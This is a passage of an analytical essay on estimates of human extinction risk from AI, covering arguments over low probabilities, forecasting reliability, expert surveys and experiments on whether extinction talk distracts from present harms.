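Chappell argues for AI safety without assuming that disaster is likely. He thinks somebody will eventually build a superintelligence, and that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1 per cent chance that this happens within five years. He also thinks nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it. He concludes that the risk is credible enough to deserve urgent research and some precautions.

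His 1 per cent is the probability that the technology arrives soon. The probability of extinction also depends on how likely people are to survive the technology.

| Chance of superintelligence within five years | Chance that it then kills everyone | Overall risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
| 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |

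Even the last row justifies some spending if the spending works. Critics of such arguments often say it won't, because nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that doesn't exist yet. They also say that AI safety already receives plenty of money. Both objections are compatible with Chappell's 1 per cent. The donor had the same kind of reason for preferring bed nets even when she took extinction seriously.

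*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* disputes the common intuition that an unprecedented disaster must have at least a 1 or 5 per cent chance because smaller disasters have happened. It argues that probabilities in large systems often approach 0 or 1. For example, the chance that 40 coins all land heads is below one in a trillion. It also argues that earlier scientific and industrial revolutions ran into diminishing returns long before they produced anything like superintelligence.

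The coin example works because the tosses are independent, but the steps towards a disaster may not be. The essay also mentions a less trivial case from the mathematics of random networks. Suppose there are a million points, with links between randomly chosen pairs. A route along the links that visits every point once and returns to the start almost certainly doesn't exist if the points average 12 links each, but almost certainly does if they average 22.

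This is a good example of a probability near 0 or 1, but it doesn't help someone who hasn't counted the links. If she is 90 per cent confident that the average is 12 and 10 per cent confident that it is 22, her credence in a route should be about 10 per cent. Likewise, a person can believe that AI is either certain to kill everyone or certain not to, and still have a middling credence in extinction because she doesn't know which.

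Nanda had made a similar point about uncertainty, saying that he was a firm atheist but that his chance of changing his mind after long reflection was well above 10⁻²⁰. The essay replies that historical patterns are themselves strong evidence, which an opponent must answer with contrary evidence or a definite flaw in the method. The essay is right that not every frightening idea deserves a probability of at least 1 per cent. But past revolutions are weak evidence about a machine that might be cleverer than its builders, and model uncertainty again makes a very small number hard to justify. One reader asked why the essay didn't count the extinction of other human species as evidence on the other side.

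### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using any of these numbers. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say a forecaster can justify an estimate to a skeptic with past cases, a theory of how the event would happen, or a record of good personal judgment. Past cases work for car insurance, and observation combined with physics works for asteroids, because astronomers can infer the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones. Extinction from AI has no comparable cases or theory. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, notes that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low estimate, but only for today's technology.

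That leaves judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can check whose judgment is good. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it, and the other does the same, except that he never goes below 1 per cent, even for events with a one in a million chance. Under a common scoring method, he loses only about 0.01 points each time such an event fails to happen. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure of showing that he is the worse forecaster.

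The same method gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to something that then happens. Unsure forecasters therefore have a reason to choose a number at the high end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect other upward biases, since people who worry about AI are more likely to study or forecast it.

They don't conclude that the risk is zero, and they want policies that suit a range of estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence, and they think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects could help. They oppose restrictions on AI development, such as limits on releasing models openly, because they think a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

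A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is odd for Narayanan and Kapoor to say that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The reader also asked why policies should have to work if the risk is negligible but not if it is high.

I think this is a serious problem for their rule. Fire insurance is a waste of money if the risk of fire is negligible, and so is the 100-life measure if the catastrophe will never happen. A rule that approves only policies that are worthwhile even without the disaster would reject nearly all insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that insurers know how often houses burn down, and that insurance doesn't force anyone to give up a freedom because of a guess. Refusing to restrict people on a guess is a reasonable political principle, but it gives zero decision weight to the part of the risk nobody can measure,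 at least when the government is considering such restrictions.

Governments may not have to choose between made-up numbers and no analysis. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert judgment may be the best evidence available and recommends tools for describing uncertainty without probabilities. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's credence in an AI catastrophe.)

### Estimates since 2023

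Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. A smaller group received one version of their extinction question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that group's answers. AI Impacts, the organization behind the survey, ran another in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers from May and June 2026, and Narayanan and Kapoor give the figures from the institute's 2022 tournament.

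| Respondents | Date | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Experienced forecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 1,489 respondents to AI Impacts | December 2024 | Extinction or permanent severe disempowerment | 10% |
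| AI experts | May to June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| AI experts | May to June 2026 | The same, if progress is rapid | 10% |

The researchers' median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but individual researchers may not have changed their minds. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted for the later survey replied, and they may not be the people who answered the earlier one. The means were much closer together, at 16.2 and 18 per cent. Both are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. People who choose to attend an event about the risk can be more worried still. The audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5 per cent before the discussion began.

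The outcomes differ too. Humanity could lose control of its future without anyone dying, and a catastrophe that killed a tenth of the population would leave more than 7 billion people alive. In the institute's survey, "rapid" progress means that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was 1 per cent with rapid progress and 0.08 per cent with slow progress.

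Other reports of "10 per cent" refer to much smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results within five years if business continued as usual. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as catastrophic, whereas human extinction would mean about 8,000 times as many deaths.

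The same figure appears in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put the researchers' question to 241 AI models. Their median estimate was 10.0 per cent, and 90 per cent of the estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because the models learned from much of the same human writing.

Some people who build AI systems are more alarmed. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. He said this in a series of interviews whose makers acknowledge that they reached people mostly through their own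 contacts.

Some experts remain skeptical. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute complains that nobody could prove such predictions wrong. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, says an AI system would struggle to make a deadly virus because the sequence, temperature and order of assembly all have to be right. This is a good reason to lower one's credence in that route to extinction, but it doesn't apply to other routes.

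Even the lowest figure in the table, 0.38 per cent, is too high for extinction from AI to be a case for Pascal's Wager or the usual rules about tiny probabilities. It is 38 times Buffon's threshold and amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. Most of the public dispute is therefore about whether to trust these numbers at all and what anyone could usefully do about the risk.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

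Someone who trusts the numbers might still keep quiet about them if discussing extinction made people neglect present harms. Richards and colleagues thought it probably would, because people and institutions have limited attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants.

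The experiment had four groups. One read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

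| Effect of reading about extinction | First result | Result in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Perceived impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |
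| Perceived likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |

"Correction" here means an adjustment for testing many hypotheses at once. The headlines about extinction made people take that risk more seriously without consistently making them less concerned about immediate harms. In every group of the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. The drop of 0.42 is the best evidence for distraction, but it came from the second experiment, with 3,000 people, and wasn't replicated in the third, with 4,800.

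The experiments can't settle the whole dispute. They measured what members of the public in the United States and Britain thought after reading five headlines, while Richards and colleagues were also worried about laws, research funding and companies' priorities. A government department may have to drop one project to start another even if its staff remain concerned about both. Years of news coverage could also affect people differently.

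Campaigners have a separate reason to talk about nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work at foundations and a campaign agency, argue that warnings about extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement. They cite evidence that concern about AI rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Someone who thinks extinction is the larger danger could still campaign about jobs, if that were the best way to win support for rules that reduce both risks.
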